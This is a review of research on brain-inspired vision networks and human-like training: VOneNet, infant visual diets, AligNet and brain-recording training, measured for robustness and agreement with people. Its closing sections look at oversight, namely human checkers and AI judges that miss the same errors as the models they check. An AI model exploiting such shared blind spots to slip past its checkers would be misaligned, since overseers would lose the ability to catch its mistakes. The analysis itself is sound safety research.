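Dapello, Marques and colleagues reported in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020) that networks whose units better predicted the responses of neurons in monkey primary visual cortex (V1) also resisted adversarial examples better, with a correlation of 0.85 across 30 networks. They then built VOneNet by replacing the first layers of a standard network with a model of V1 and training only the layers after it.

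The model begins with filters that each respond to stripes of a certain width and angle at one place in the picture. The mix of widths and angles matches measurements from monkeys. Half the units, modelled on V1's "simple cells", pass on a filter's response if it is positive. The other half, modelled on "complex cells", combine two slightly offset filters, so they still respond if the stripe shifts a little. The model then adds random noise to every unit, with a variance equal to the unit's activity, because a real neuron's spike count varies by about that much when a monkey sees the same picture repeatedly.

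The control was a ResNet-50 without the V1 model, trained in the same way. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet pictures that each network labelled correctly, and includes a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples.

| Network | Under attack | Blur, noise, bad weather and similar | Unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16.4 | 38.8 | 75.6 |
| ResNet-50 with V1 model | 51.1 | 40.0 | 71.7 |
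| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 52.3 | 32.3 | 62.4 |

The V1 model protected against attacks almost as well as adversarial training, which takes far more computing, but it hardly helped with ordinary image corruption. The attacks were also very weak. In one kind, no pixel could change by more than 1/255 of the brightness range.

Most of the protection depended on the noise. When Dapello and colleagues removed it and retrained the network, accuracy under attack fell by 30.6 points, leaving the filters alone only about 4 points ahead of ResNet-50. But adding noise to an ordinary ResNet-50 produced less than half of VOneNet's total improvement on attacked and corrupted pictures. The filters and noise work together, partly by changing what the later layers learn. A network trained with noise kept more than half of its gain when the experimenters switched the noise off for the attack.

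The noise doesn't have to imitate neurons. In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) replaced it with plain random noise of a fixed size, and the network did about as well. They also explained why noise helps. In an ordinary network, an image always produces the same internal activity, so even a small attack produces activity the image never would. With noise, the image produces a small range of activity. A weak attack shifts this range so little that it still overlaps the original one, and the later layers respond to the altered image as they would to another noisy showing of the original. Adversarial training instead teaches the network to keep altered versions of an image close together from layer to layer. This account suggests that noise should stop helping once an attack is strong enough to move the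 activity entirely outside its original range.

The monkey measurements contributed little to the protection against attacks. Choosing the filters' properties evenly from the same ranges, ignoring how common each is in V1, raised accuracy under attack by 0.4 points compared with the brain-like version, but lowered accuracy on corrupted pictures by about a point. In 2023, *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1* found a similar loss on corrupted pictures using a smaller set of images, 8.7 per cent in relative terms.

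### Stronger attacks

Later experiments confirmed that the protection fades quickly as attacks get stronger. In *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025) tested their own version of VOneNet against these attacks. When each pixel could change by up to one step in 255, it classified 30.4 per cent of images correctly, compared with 0.4 per cent for ResNet-50. Its accuracy fell to 1.2 per cent at four steps and to zero at 16.

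Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, tested networks against attacks of eight steps, the usual strength for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Under one standard attack, a small network with the V1 model got 9.5 per cent right, about the same as guessing, and an adversarially trained network got 31.5. Under AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, the V1 model got 27.6 per cent and the adversarially trained network got 26.2. A real attacker would use whichever method worked best, so the scores to compare are the lowest ones, 9.5 per cent for the V1 model and 26.2 for adversarial training.

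Su and Kempe then replaced the V1 model with wavelets, fixed mathematical ripples of various widths and angles, and added plain noise. With a moderate amount of noise, the lowest score was 24.8 per cent, but accuracy on unaltered pictures was only 46 per cent, compared with 59 for the V1 model. Because wavelets also detect stripes, this result is stronger evidence against copying monkey V1 in detail than against starting with stripe detectors.

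A more serious doubt is whether the original attacks worked properly. These attacks follow the network's gradient, which indicates how the answer would change if each pixel changed. Noise can scramble the gradient and make a network look safer than it is. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tried to run AutoAttack on a large collection of networks and had to drop all seven VOne models because of altered or hidden gradients. They suggest that the earlier results may have been overestimates. But failing to run an attack doesn't show that it would have succeeded, and Dapello and colleagues had taken precautions, such as averaging ten noisy gradients at every step. The gain is probably real against very small changes and close to nothing against larger ones that people would still barely notice.

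Hoak and colleagues also tested whether networks that resemble brains are safer in general. Among the 118 networks they could attack, the average match with brain recordings explained at most 13 per cent of the variation in robustness, whereas a correlation of 0.85, like the one that inspired VOneNet, would explain 72 per cent. The two findings are compatible, because the 2020 study measured the match with V1 neurons responding to textures, and that match was one of the best single predictors of resistance to small attacks among Hoak and colleagues' 106 benchmarks.

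### Ordinary training as a rival

Piper and colleagues put a model of the retina and the visual part of the thalamus in front of the V1 model. This added stage first adjusts for the picture's overall brightness. Its filters then compare the brightness or colour of a spot with that of its surroundings, and a later step adjusts for local contrast, much as the eye does. The full network, EVNet, had a shape bias of 49 per cent, compared with 32 for VOneNet and 19 for ResNet-50.

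They also trained a plain ResNet-50 with PRIME, a method that applies varied random distortions to the training pictures. The figures are again percentages correct, and some of the attacks are stronger than those in the first table.

| Network | Attacks | Corruptions | Drawings, cartoons and similar | Unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 8.3 | 39.1 | 33.3 | 75.4 |
| VOneNet | 26.1 | 40.4 | 37.1 | 72.9 |
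| EVNet | 28.3 | 41.9 | 38.1 | 70.4 |
| ResNet-50 with PRIME | 14.3 | 52.6 | 42.8 | 76.0 |
| EVNet with PRIME | 30.7 | 53.2 | 44.2 | 72.0 |

Changing the training pictures with PRIME worked better than either brain-like design on everything except attacks, without lowering accuracy on unaltered pictures. Combining the two approaches gave the best average over the three kinds of difficulty, with EVNet plus PRIME only 0.6 points ahead of VOneNet plus PRIME. So the brain-like parts add something that this training doesn't, mainly protection against weak attacks.

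The comparison is even less favourable when larger networks are included. The networks discussed so far are all small by current standards and learned from about 1.3 million photographs. Vision transformers have no visual cortex built in, yet one trained on 14 million images beat the average person on distorted pictures, and another, far larger one reached a shape bias of 87 per cent. The review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) finds that transformers often cope better than convolutional networks with natural corruption but are just as open to deliberate attack. More data has closed the gaps that a V1 model barely narrowed, but not the gap in resisting deliberate attack, which a V1 model did narrow for small changes to the image. Nobody seems to have tested whether a V1 model still helps when placed in front of a very large network.

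### Loops

Most vision networks are feedforward, meaning they pass a signal once from the picture to the answer. The cortex also has recurrent connections, which loop back within an area or from later areas to earlier ones, so it can keep processing a picture. A 2019 study by Kohitij Kar and colleagues suggests that this extra time matters. They collected pictures that monkeys recognised easily but feedforward networks got wrong. Neurons in the monkeys' inferior temporal (IT) cortex took about 30 milliseconds longer to signal the object in those pictures than in pictures the networks also got right.

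Courtney Spoerer and colleagues (2020) compared networks with loops to feedforward networks that had the same number of adjustable connections. The networks with loops were more accurate, and the number of cycles they needed for a picture was a better predictor of how long people took on it than the feedforward networks were. A network that processes a picture in a single pass can't easily produce this human-like pattern.

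Loops don't give a network an entirely new kind of computation, however. Suppose a layer's activity at each cycle is

*h*ₜ = *f*(*Wx* + *Uh*ₜ₋₁)

where *x* is the input, *W* and *U* are connection strengths and *f* is the unit's response. Three cycles compute exactly what a feedforward network with three layers would compute if every layer used the same *W* and *U* and also received *x*. A deep ordinary network could learn this, though nothing would push it to. The loop saves connections and makes the network prefer solutions that repeat one operation. Linsley and colleagues make the same point about scale: loops are hard to run efficiently on the chips that train large networks, and an ordinary network with the right data and training goal might learn the same strategy anyway.

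The results for CORnet-S are discouraging, since it has loops but made much the same mistakes as ResNet-50. Dapello and colleagues tested it with and without their V1 model attached. Without it, the stronger of their two sets of attacks cut CORnet-S's accuracy nearly to chance, as it did for the networks with no loops. Loops do seem to help networks match neurons. Linsley and colleagues plotted accuracy against the match with IT, and the curve turns downwards at a network that combines loops with a V1 front end. But a good match with neurons is weak evidence of a shared strategy.

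### Maps

Neighbouring cells in the visual cortex tend to respond to similar things. Across V1, for instance, the stripe angle that cells respond to most strongly changes gradually from one cell to the next. A convolutional network can't have a map of this kind because it applies the same filters at every position.

Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, built networks called All-TNNs, in which each layer is a flat sheet and each unit learns its own connections. Training minimises

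total error = classification error + α × difference between neighbours' connections

so a larger α produces a smoother map. They used two controls, a convolutional network and a locally connected network, which is the same design with α set to zero.

To compare the networks with people, researchers showed 30 participants objects for 40 milliseconds at one of 25 positions on a screen. People recognise some objects better in some positions, so the researchers mapped accuracy by position for each object category. The convolutional network's maps correlated with people's at 0.10, the locally connected network's at 0.24 and the best All-TNN's at 0.33. Variability in the human data limited the possible correlation to 0.87. More than half of the improvement came from letting each position learn its own filters, and the rest from the All-TNN's smoothness.

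A general preference for the centre of the screen could account for some of this, so Lu and colleagues also compared how the maps differ from one category to another. An All-TNN with a moderate α scored 0.19 and the convolutional network 0.02, where the limit was 0.67. This is the clearest case of a brain-like structure making a network's pattern of success more like people's. The finding is narrow, though, because it concerns where on the screen people see well rather than how they cope with unfamiliar pictures. The All-TNNs were also less accurate, at 36 per cent over 565 categories against 43 per cent for the convolutional network.

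The benefits depend on how the designer makes the map. Truong and Hasson (2025), in *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs Through Weight Similarity*, arranged 121 units of a small network in a square grid and made neighbours have either similar incoming connections or similar activity. Only the first version produced smooth maps. When the experimenters corrupted the final connections, its accuracy on handwritten digits fell by 5 to 10 per cent, against 10 to 20 per cent for the second version. With noisy pictures, the first version approached or beat the ordinary control only when the pressure towards similarity was strongest. Moderate pressure reduced accuracy by up to 3 per cent.

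### Spikes

Spiking networks copy the brain's signals more literally than any of these designs. Engineers often make them by converting ordinary trained networks, and some arithmetic shows why a converted network should generalise like the original.

Suppose a spiking unit receives an input *z* at every step and adds it to a running total. When the total reaches a threshold, here 1, the unit sends a spike and subtracts 1. After *T* steps and *N* spikes, the remainder is *R* = *Tz* − *N*, and so the rate of spiking is

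*N*/*T* = *z* − *R*/*T*

If *z* is between 0 and 1, the remainder also stays between 0 and 1, so the rate differs from *z* by less than 1/*T*. With *z* = 0.37, the unit sends 3 spikes in 10 steps, a rate of 0.3, and 37 spikes in 100 steps. If *z* is negative, the unit never spikes. Many ordinary units behave the same way, outputting *z* when it is positive and 0 otherwise.

Converting a conventional network into a spiking one keeps the connections and replaces each output with a firing rate that approximates it. In deep networks, spikes arrive unevenly and errors build up, so a close match may need many time steps, but the match improves as steps are added. A classifier that identifies cows by the grass around them would still label an empty meadow "cow" after conversion, even on a neuromorphic chip. The only answers likely to change are those where the top scores were already nearly equal.

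A network that learns with spikes from the start could be different, because it can use the timing of spikes as well as their rate. Some researchers have reported that such networks resist adversarial examples better. However, a spike is all or nothing, so it has no useful gradient, and an attacker must substitute a smooth approximation. Nuo Xu, Kaleel Mahmood and colleagues found in 2022 that an attack's success depends heavily on the approximation used. A poor choice makes the network look more robust than it is, and the VOneNet results are uncertain for the same reason.

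A fair test would train a spiking network and an ordinary network with the same layers on the same pictures, then compare both with people, picture by picture, on unfamiliar distortions. No well-known study has done this. Existing comparisons usually report accuracy on standard tests and energy use, and a spiking network is considered a success if it roughly matches the ordinary one.

### Language and reasoning

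Most brain-inspired language models have had similar tests. In *TopoNets*, Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty (2025) gave two small language models a map-like layout by rewarding each layer for resembling a blurred copy of itself. They reported lower-dimensional activity and better efficiency. They also tested the models on BLiMP, which checks whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in each pair. The smaller model did about as well as its control, and the other came close. However, a BLiMP score can't show whether the same sentences are hard for a model and for people.

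In September 2025, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released SpikingBrain, which applies spiking ideas to much larger language models. They converted Qwen, an existing open model, and continued training it on a small fraction of the usual amount of text. They reported that it scored about as well as ordinary open models and ran faster on long texts. Most of the model's knowledge came from Qwen, so there was little reason to expect it to generalise differently.

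The best-known reasoning model of this sort is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which Guan Wang and colleagues published in June 2025. It has a slow module for planning and a fast one for details, modelled on the different speeds at which areas of the brain work. With only 27 million connections, it scored about 40 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one.

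The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, examined the model that August. The model scored 32 per cent on puzzles that were not public. When the foundation replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size, the score hardly changed. The gains came largely from training on many altered versions of each puzzle and from having the model repeatedly revise its own answer during training, a part of the procedure that had attracted less attention. In October Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau dropped the two modules and the biological reasoning. The resulting single network, with 7 million connections, scored about 45 per cent.

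None of this work tested whether the models failed on the same puzzles as people, though Solim LeGris and colleagues had published the answers of more than 1,700 people to the same kind of puzzle in 2024. Calculating an error-consistency score from those answers would have taken little extra effort.

### The wrong level

Marr's levels help to explain these results. Filters, noise, maps and spikes belong mostly to the implementation level, and a network can use them while following almost any procedure for recognising objects. Mineault and colleagues worried that copying only the higher levels might leave out something important. These experiments show the opposite risk, that engineers copy the implementation and get a different algorithm from the brain's.

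The VOneNet results contain an example. The versions with and without noise predicted the activity of V1 neurons about equally well, yet one resisted attacks far better than the other. Piper and colleagues found that removing EVNet's adjustment for brightness, or the pathway modelled on the cells that carry fine detail and colour, greatly increased its shape bias. Making the network less like the eye made it more like a person by that measure. (Removing the fine-detail pathway also cut its accuracy on unaltered pictures from 70 to 61 per cent, so it may simply have become worse at seeing texture.)

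Structure still matters, because it is one source of a network's inductive bias. Linsley and colleagues doubt that maps or neuronal noise would emerge in a network unless someone built them in, and the smoothness of the All-TNNs brought them closer to people. But much also depends on training. Lu and colleagues trained some All-TNNs without category labels by teaching them to recognise altered copies of the same picture. These networks developed similar maps and a similar general preference for certain positions, but the human-like differences between categories disappeared, with a correlation of −0.01. When the researchers instead moved every training picture 30 pixels towards the bottom right, the region of the sheet with the most varied filters moved too, and the network's agreement with people fell.

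## Does human-like training make networks generalise like people?

The All-TNNs' agreement with people depended on their training as well as their design. Other researchers have kept a network's design fixed and changed only what it learns from, using an infant's view of the world, people's judgements of which things are alike, maps of the parts of a picture that people rely on, and recordings from animals' brains.

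### Growing up from blurred to sharp

Newborns' vision is blurred and nearly colourless, and they can't make out faint contrasts. Lukas Vogelsang and colleagues suggested in 2018 that this poor early vision is useful because it makes the brain combine information across large parts of a scene before it can see fine detail. They wanted to explain why children who have cataract surgery late, and so skip the blurriest stage, often have lasting trouble telling faces apart.

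Tim Kietzmann's group at the University of Osnabrück, which also worked on the All-TNNs, and colleagues at the Freie Universität Berlin turned the idea into a training method. They published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de IA inspirado en el desarrollo infantil podría acercar la* (2026). The researchers collected measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25 and used them to degrade a network's training pictures, severely at first and then less and less. They call this a developmental visual diet.

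The simplest part of the diet mixes a grey copy of each picture with the coloured one, adding more colour as the network "ages". Another part blurs the picture. Newborn vision is roughly 20/600, so a newborn sees from 20 feet what an adult with normal sight sees from 600. For a picture 224 pixels wide, the researchers' formula gives a blur with a spread of about 9 pixels for a newborn and 0.3 pixels for an adult.

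The remaining part imitates poor sensitivity to contrast. Mathematically, any picture is a sum of ripples of different widths and strengths, and this step deletes every ripple whose power is below

threshold = strongest ripple's power × β × (1 − *C*)

Here *C* is contrast sensitivity, which rises from about 0 at birth to 1 in adulthood, and β sets how much a newborn misses. A further term makes the threshold fall faster at later ages. With β at 0.0001, as in two of the three versions the group tested, a ripple with 0.00006 times the power of the strongest is invisible to the "newborn" network and first appears when *C* passes 0.4.

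The group trained an ordinary ResNet-50 for 300 passes through the photographs. In the slowest version, each pass counted as one month of life, so the network reached age 25 at the end of training. In the fastest, it reached 25 after 75 passes. Without the diet, the network's shape bias (its tendency to go by shape when shape and texture conflict) was 0.34. With the diet, it was 0.70 in the fastest version, 0.83 in the middle one and 0.90 in the slowest. People scored about 0.96 in the original experiments. Infobae reports that the method does not reduce accuracy, but the researchers describe a trade-off between shape bias and accuracy on ordinary photographs.

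They also tried each part of the diet separately. Contrast alone produced about as much shape bias as the whole diet, which is surprising because earlier work had concentrated on blur. Their explanation is that blur removes fine detail whether it is strong or faint, while the contrast step removes faint patterns at any scale. Strong, broad patterns of light and dark tend to outline objects, while faint ones carry little beyond texture. They trained only one network for each comparison, so the smaller differences are unreliable.

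To check whether any mixture of degraded pictures would have the same effect, the group trained a network on the same pictures in random order. From an "age" of about 20 months, this network chose by shape less often than the one trained in developmental order. The order therefore matters for shape bias, but this control does not show whether it matters for recognising degraded pictures.

A harder test uses scenes arranged to form the shape of an object, such as a forest whose trees outline a guitar. A network trained on the infant diet named the hidden shape 36 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent after ordinary training. Networks trained on repainted photographs, the method of Geirhos and Michaelis, also have a high shape bias, but they did poorly on this test. A network that relies on shape in one kind of picture can evidently still be poor at finding it in another.

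The researchers add that large commercial models such as GPT-4o also failed this test. That comparison is weak because the researchers asked each model to choose one of 1,000 labels for the image and did not mention a hidden shape, so a label for the scene would be a reasonable answer.

On severely damaged pictures, the network trained on the diet was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network when the damage was noise, blur or bad weather, and three to four times as accurate when it was a fault such as heavy compression. As the blur increased, the diet-trained network's average accuracy fell at roughly the same rate as that of 20 people.

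The results against deliberate attacks call for more caution. Under one standard attack, accuracy rose from 11 to 39 per cent, but the attack could change each pixel by at most a thousandth of the brightness range, about a quarter of what the weak attacks on VOneNet allowed. The group also counts random noise as an attack, and the infant-trained network beat adversarially trained ones against it, but random noise isn't designed to fool a particular network.

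### What else a baby's view contains

A second group has found benefits from training networks on visual experience like an infant's. In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai and Lin (2026) combined gradual changes in colour and sharpness with continuity over time, using videos of objects and footage from cameras on infants' heads. Their networks learned without labels and went through this infant stage before ordinary training. They judged depth and recognised objects better than networks given only the ordinary training, on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of picture.

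Besides poor eyesight, seeing the same object from many angles may be a useful part of infancy. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, trained ordinary transformers on what a moving agent would see. The networks relied mainly on colour at first but on shape by the end, and controlled experiments traced the change to seeing many views of the same object. A child who crawls round a chair gets those views, whereas a photograph on the internet usually shows a chair from only one angle.

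However, training can't give a network a preference it is unable to learn. In *Teaching deep networks to see shape*, Jarvers and Neumann (2024) made simple images in which shape, colour or texture could each predict the label. Some architectures never learned to use shape. Others could use it but favoured colour and texture, which the researchers traced to the usual training method of adding up the changes computed from many images before adjusting the connections. The preference for texture therefore comes partly from the learning procedure, and better images might only compensate for it.

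### People's sense of what belongs together

An ordinary network may place a lizard close to plants and fruit because they share a colour, texture or background, whereas people group lizards with other animals. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) tried to teach networks the human grouping with a method called AligNet, described in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. The work later appeared in *Nature* (Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, *When AI “thinks” like us*).

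The researchers started from 4.7 million choices that 12,340 people had made about pictures of 1,854 objects. For each choice, a person saw three pictures and picked the odd one out. The data covered very few pictures, and networks trained directly on the choices nearly always became worse at recognising new things. So the researchers used the choices to adjust one strong network, the teacher, and had it produce more choices.

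The teacher was SigLIP, which had learned from images with captions. The researchers left its connections alone and fitted only a linear transformation of its output, which raised its agreement with people's choices from 44 to 62 per cent. Guessing would give 33 per cent, and people's own inconsistency limits the score to about 67. Next they sorted about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs into clusters according to the adjusted teacher, and drew 10 million sets of three, with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. For each set the teacher gave a probability that each pair was the most alike:

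P(pair) = e^(pair's similarity) / sum of e^(similarity) over the three pairs

Suppose the teacher gives a dog and a wolf a similarity score of 2, and gives dog and car, and wolf and car, scores of 0. The probabilities are then 0.79 for dog and wolf and 0.11 for each of the other pairs. A student network that relies on background might give the 0.79 to wolf and car instead, if both are pictured in snow. Its error would then be 1.36, leaving out a scaling constant, compared with 0 if it matched the teacher. Training reduces this error, while a penalty keeps the student's connections close to their starting values to preserve what it has already learned.

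Muttenthaler and colleagues then asked 473 new people to pick the odd one out of three ImageNet pictures. The table shows the percentage of the networks' choices that matched the majority's when the three pictures came from different categories. The middle column is a control in which the students learned from a teacher that had never been adjusted to people.

| Student | Before | Unadjusted teacher | Human-adjusted teacher |
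|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labelled photographs | 36.1 | 56.2 | 67.7 |
| DINOv2 (no labels) | 57.4 | 49.4 | 68.6 |
| SigLIP, smaller version (captions) | 46.9 | 51.7 | 68.5 |

An individual matched the majority of the other people only 62 per cent of the time. The networks' higher scores don't mean that they are more human-like than people, since a network that always gives the typical answer will match the majority more often than an individual with quirks. The networks also became more uncertain on choices that people made more slowly. On these same choices, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times rose from close to zero in most cases to 0.4 or more.

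Researchers would expect networks trained on human choices to match human choices better, but these networks also improved at tasks unrelated to finding the odd one out. With one labelled example per category, they did better in 32 of 40 combinations of network and image collection. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks often misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Every network also got better at tasks such as recognising poodles as dogs after learning "dog" from other breeds.

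But students of the unadjusted control teacher got most of the same improvement in learning from one example, so most of that improvement seems to have come from imitating a strong network rather than from the human data. Human adjustment added a small further gain in 80 of 110 combinations, which is consistent enough to be real. The human data did account for most of the shift towards human-like similarity judgements, at least for DINOv2 and SigLIP.

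The gains were also smaller for damaged pictures, averaging 1.8 points, and the SigLIP networks got slightly worse. For SigLIP 2, a stronger successor, the effect on unusual ImageNet pictures was negligible or negative. Training on human judgements may help less when the starting network is better.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested networks trained on Ecoset, an image collection whose 565 everyday categories are meant to reflect people's surroundings better than ImageNet's 1,000. These networks did poorly on human similarity judgements. The paper says they did worse than ImageNet networks in most comparisons, but its own figures show an even split, six to six. The widest gap was for ResNet-50 on sets with two pictures from the same category, where the ImageNet version matched people 92 per cent of the time and the Ecoset version 64 per cent. Training on more natural categories evidently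 does not make up for a lack of information about how people group things.

### Where people look

In 2022 Thomas Fel, Drew Linsley, Thomas Serre and colleagues proposed a way to counter the falling agreement between networks' feature-importance maps and people's. Their neural harmoniser adds a second term to ordinary training:

total error = classification error + α × difference between the network's map and people's map

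The ClickMe game provided maps of the parts of a picture people use to recognise objects. Training compares these maps with the network's own at several resolutions, so the network doesn't have to copy every click. Harmonised networks relied on parts of pictures much more like the ones people use, and were at least as accurate as before.

In 2023 Linsley and colleagues reported that harmonised networks predicted activity in monkey IT better than ordinary networks of similar accuracy, even though the training used no brain recordings. They also found that attackers had to alter the parts of a picture that people use, which makes an attack easier to notice and more likely to confuse people as well. These are two of the better examples of training for one human-like trait producing others. The matching maps are still not conclusive evidence that networks and people use the same features.

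### Learning from neurons

Training on brain recordings is the most direct way to make a network's activity resemble a brain's. Zhe Li, Andreas Tolias and colleagues (2019) showed photographs to mice and recorded from thousands of neurons in their visual cortex. To remove noise from the recordings, they trained a model to predict the average responses, and used its predictions to estimate which pictures the mouse cortex represented as similar. They then penalised an image classifier when its own similarities between pictures differed from the mouse's. The classifier was about as accurate as before on clean pictures, considerably more accurate than the control networks on noisy ones, and more resistant to adversarial examples.

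Mice have very blurry vision, which may explain why networks trained on mouse brain data are more robust. In 2023 Li and colleagues reported that these networks relied more on the coarse content of pictures than ordinary networks do, as did other robust networks that had never trained on brain data. Simply blurring pictures before a network classified them gave some protection against both attacks and image damage. Blurring is much simpler than recording from mouse brains, but training on the recordings led networks to rely on coarse content without researchers having to specify that property.

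Shahd Safarani and colleagues (2021) trained a single network to classify images and to predict the responses of neurons in monkey V1. Adding the second task made the network better at classifying distorted pictures, although it had trained on none. Its performance was close to that of a network trained partly on distorted pictures. That is an impressive gain from neural recordings, but an engineer who knows which distortions to expect can get a similar one by training on them.

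The most direct evidence on human-like generalisation comes from a 2022 experiment by Joel Dapello and colleagues, who had built VOneNet. They used recordings from IT, the late visual area, in six monkeys to adjust networks that could already recognise objects. They varied the training so that some networks resembled IT more than others, and checked the resemblance on monkeys whose recordings they had not used. The more a network resembled IT, the more closely its errors matched people's, image by image, and the better it resisted attacks. The improvements carried over to pictures in a different style but not to object categories missing from the recordings.

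More recently, Zhenan Shao, Diane Beck and colleagues (2024) trained networks to match human brain scans from successive regions of the visual pathway, and the later the region, the more robust the network was. Blurry vision can't easily explain this, because the scans all came from the same people, with the same eyes, although later regions might still favour coarser information.

Recordings are scarce, which may explain the limit on categories in Dapello's experiment. Mineault and colleagues propose building "sensory digital twins", models of a sensory system accurate enough to share its robustness. Researchers could then study a twin to find out what makes it robust and build that into other systems. Li's model of the mouse cortex was a small version of such a twin, since it could supply responses to millions of pairs of pictures that no mouse had compared.

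### Does one human trait bring the others?

Human-like training has generally helped more than copying the cortex's structure. The V1 model in VOneNet barely helped with damaged pictures, while the infant diet doubled accuracy under severe damage. Even the fastest version of the diet produced a much higher shape bias than EVNet. The measurements differ in detail, but not enough to reverse the order. Copied structure did best against weak deliberate attacks. PRIME's random distortions, which aren't based on infant development, would be a harder comparison for the diet than the ordinary network was.

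The infant diet brought several improvements at once, possibly because the tests overlap. Teaching a network to ignore faint detail will raise its shape bias, help it with blur and noise, and protect it from attacks that consist of faint detail. One change could therefore improve all four scores, so the improvements don't necessarily show that a network which becomes more human-like in one way becomes more human-like in others.

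Ajay Subramanian and colleagues (2023) added noise to pictures, one ripple width (spatial frequency) at a time, and recorded which widths impaired recognition. People were sensitive to a band about one octave wide, meaning its widest ripples were about twice as wide as its narrowest. The networks' band was two to four times as broad in octaves. Adversarial training made networks more robust but broadened their band further. So a network can resist small changes to an image, as people do, while becoming less like them in the information it uses.

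AligNet shows a similar separation. Its training, which concerned meaning, greatly changed how the networks grouped animals and furniture but had little effect on how they judged the similarity of small distorted patches, a task for which researchers also have human answers.

The evidence for a wider transfer is strongest where researchers copied something close to the network's final decision, as with the harmoniser and the recordings from IT. Dapello's study is also unusual in comparing errors image by image, which the developmental diet's comparison with people under blur did not do. But even in that study, the network resembled people only on the kinds of object the monkeys had seen during the recordings. A network that makes human-like errors on cars and chairs but not on cows has learned some human answers without learning how people reach them.

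## Would human-like perception make AI systems safer?

Mineault and colleagues make the main case that a machine would be safer if some mixture of structure and training made it see as people do. They argue this under three headings from a framework that DeepMind published in 2018. Robustness means coping safely with unexpected inputs, specification means getting a system to do what people meant by an instruction, and assurance means being able to verify that it works as intended.

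As an example of a robustness problem, Mineault and colleagues describe a child running into the street during a snowstorm while a self-driving car is dealing with a broken traffic light. Nobody can collect training examples of every combination like this. If scenes vary in ten ways, such as weather, light and road surface, and each can take ten values, there are ten billion combinations but only a hundred values to learn. A person who has never seen this scene still recognises the child, the snow and the broken light, and puts them together. A machine that generalised in the same way would only need experience of the parts. People also know when they can't see well, and slow down. Mineault and colleagues count this awareness of one's own uncertainty as part of robustness, but error consistency doesn't measure it.

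However, training a network directly to resist attacks may make it more robust than teaching it to imitate a robust system. In a simulation with toy data, Mineault and colleagues trained one small network to resist attacks and taught a second to copy its internal activity as well as its answers. With the least training data, copying the activity raised the second network's accuracy under attack from 45 to 62 per cent, but training it directly on attacked examples gave 68 per cent. In another test, on small photographs, the benefit of copying shrank and then vanished as they added noise to the copied activity. The same problem could arise with real brain recordings, which are noisy.

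Human-like perception could help with specification. Suppose the owner of a gardening robot tells it to clear the dead leaves and leave the animals alone. A network that groups lizards with plants might sweep up a lizard unless the owner had thought to mention lizards. If the robot drew the boundary of "animal" where people do, the short instruction would cover the cases the owner had in mind. Perception is only part of understanding an instruction, though. A robot that identified every animal correctly might still run its leaf blower at five in the morning because it didn't understand social norms. In The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, Mineault also credits people's grasp of these norms and their ability to reason about other minds.

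Judging whether a system is safe depends partly on whether an overseer can foresee where it will fail. A manager might want to know if a camera system can monitor a dim warehouse. If the system saw as people do, the manager could look at some of its pictures and expect it to struggle with the ones they found hard to make out. An ordinary network could fail on pictures the manager finds easy and succeed on ones they find hard.

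Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, say that systems built on human cognitive processes would "fail better", in ways people can anticipate and correct. They asked leading models of late 2025 to build a web app for practising simple chess endings. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code, but most often filled the app with impossible positions. A novice programmer might have struggled to make the pieces draggable, but would have checked that the endings worked. Anyone who judged the app by its polish would have looked for mistakes in the wrong place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar danger, that people trust wrong answers because a system presents them fluently.

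### When the checker makes the same mistake

People make mistakes too, and the alterations that attackers design to fool neural networks also sway people slightly. A machine with human weaknesses would tend to fail in the same cases as the person checking it.

Suppose the machine and its checker each miss 10 per cent of the dangerous items in a stream of X-rayed luggage. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. If they miss exactly the same items, 10 per cent get through and the checker adds nothing. Between these extremes,

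share that both miss = 0.01 + 0.09ρ

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. For two observers with equal error rates, ρ is the same number as error consistency. A high score is evidence that the machine sees as people do, and it also means that a human checker will catch fewer of its mistakes.

This only seems to contradict the argument from assurance, because foreseeing a failure is different from catching it. An overseer who knows that people see poorly in fog can keep a human-like machine out of it. But people make many mistakes without noticing. Someone who doesn't know that they overlook a certain kind of object has no reason to suspect that the machine overlooks it too.

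### Models that check one another

Developers already use AI models to mark other models' answers and supervise their training, so researchers have studied what happens when a checker resembles what it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, whereas random choices would have matched 33 per cent of the time. Tempting wrong answers would produce some of this agreement in people too. But more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Models used as judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves.

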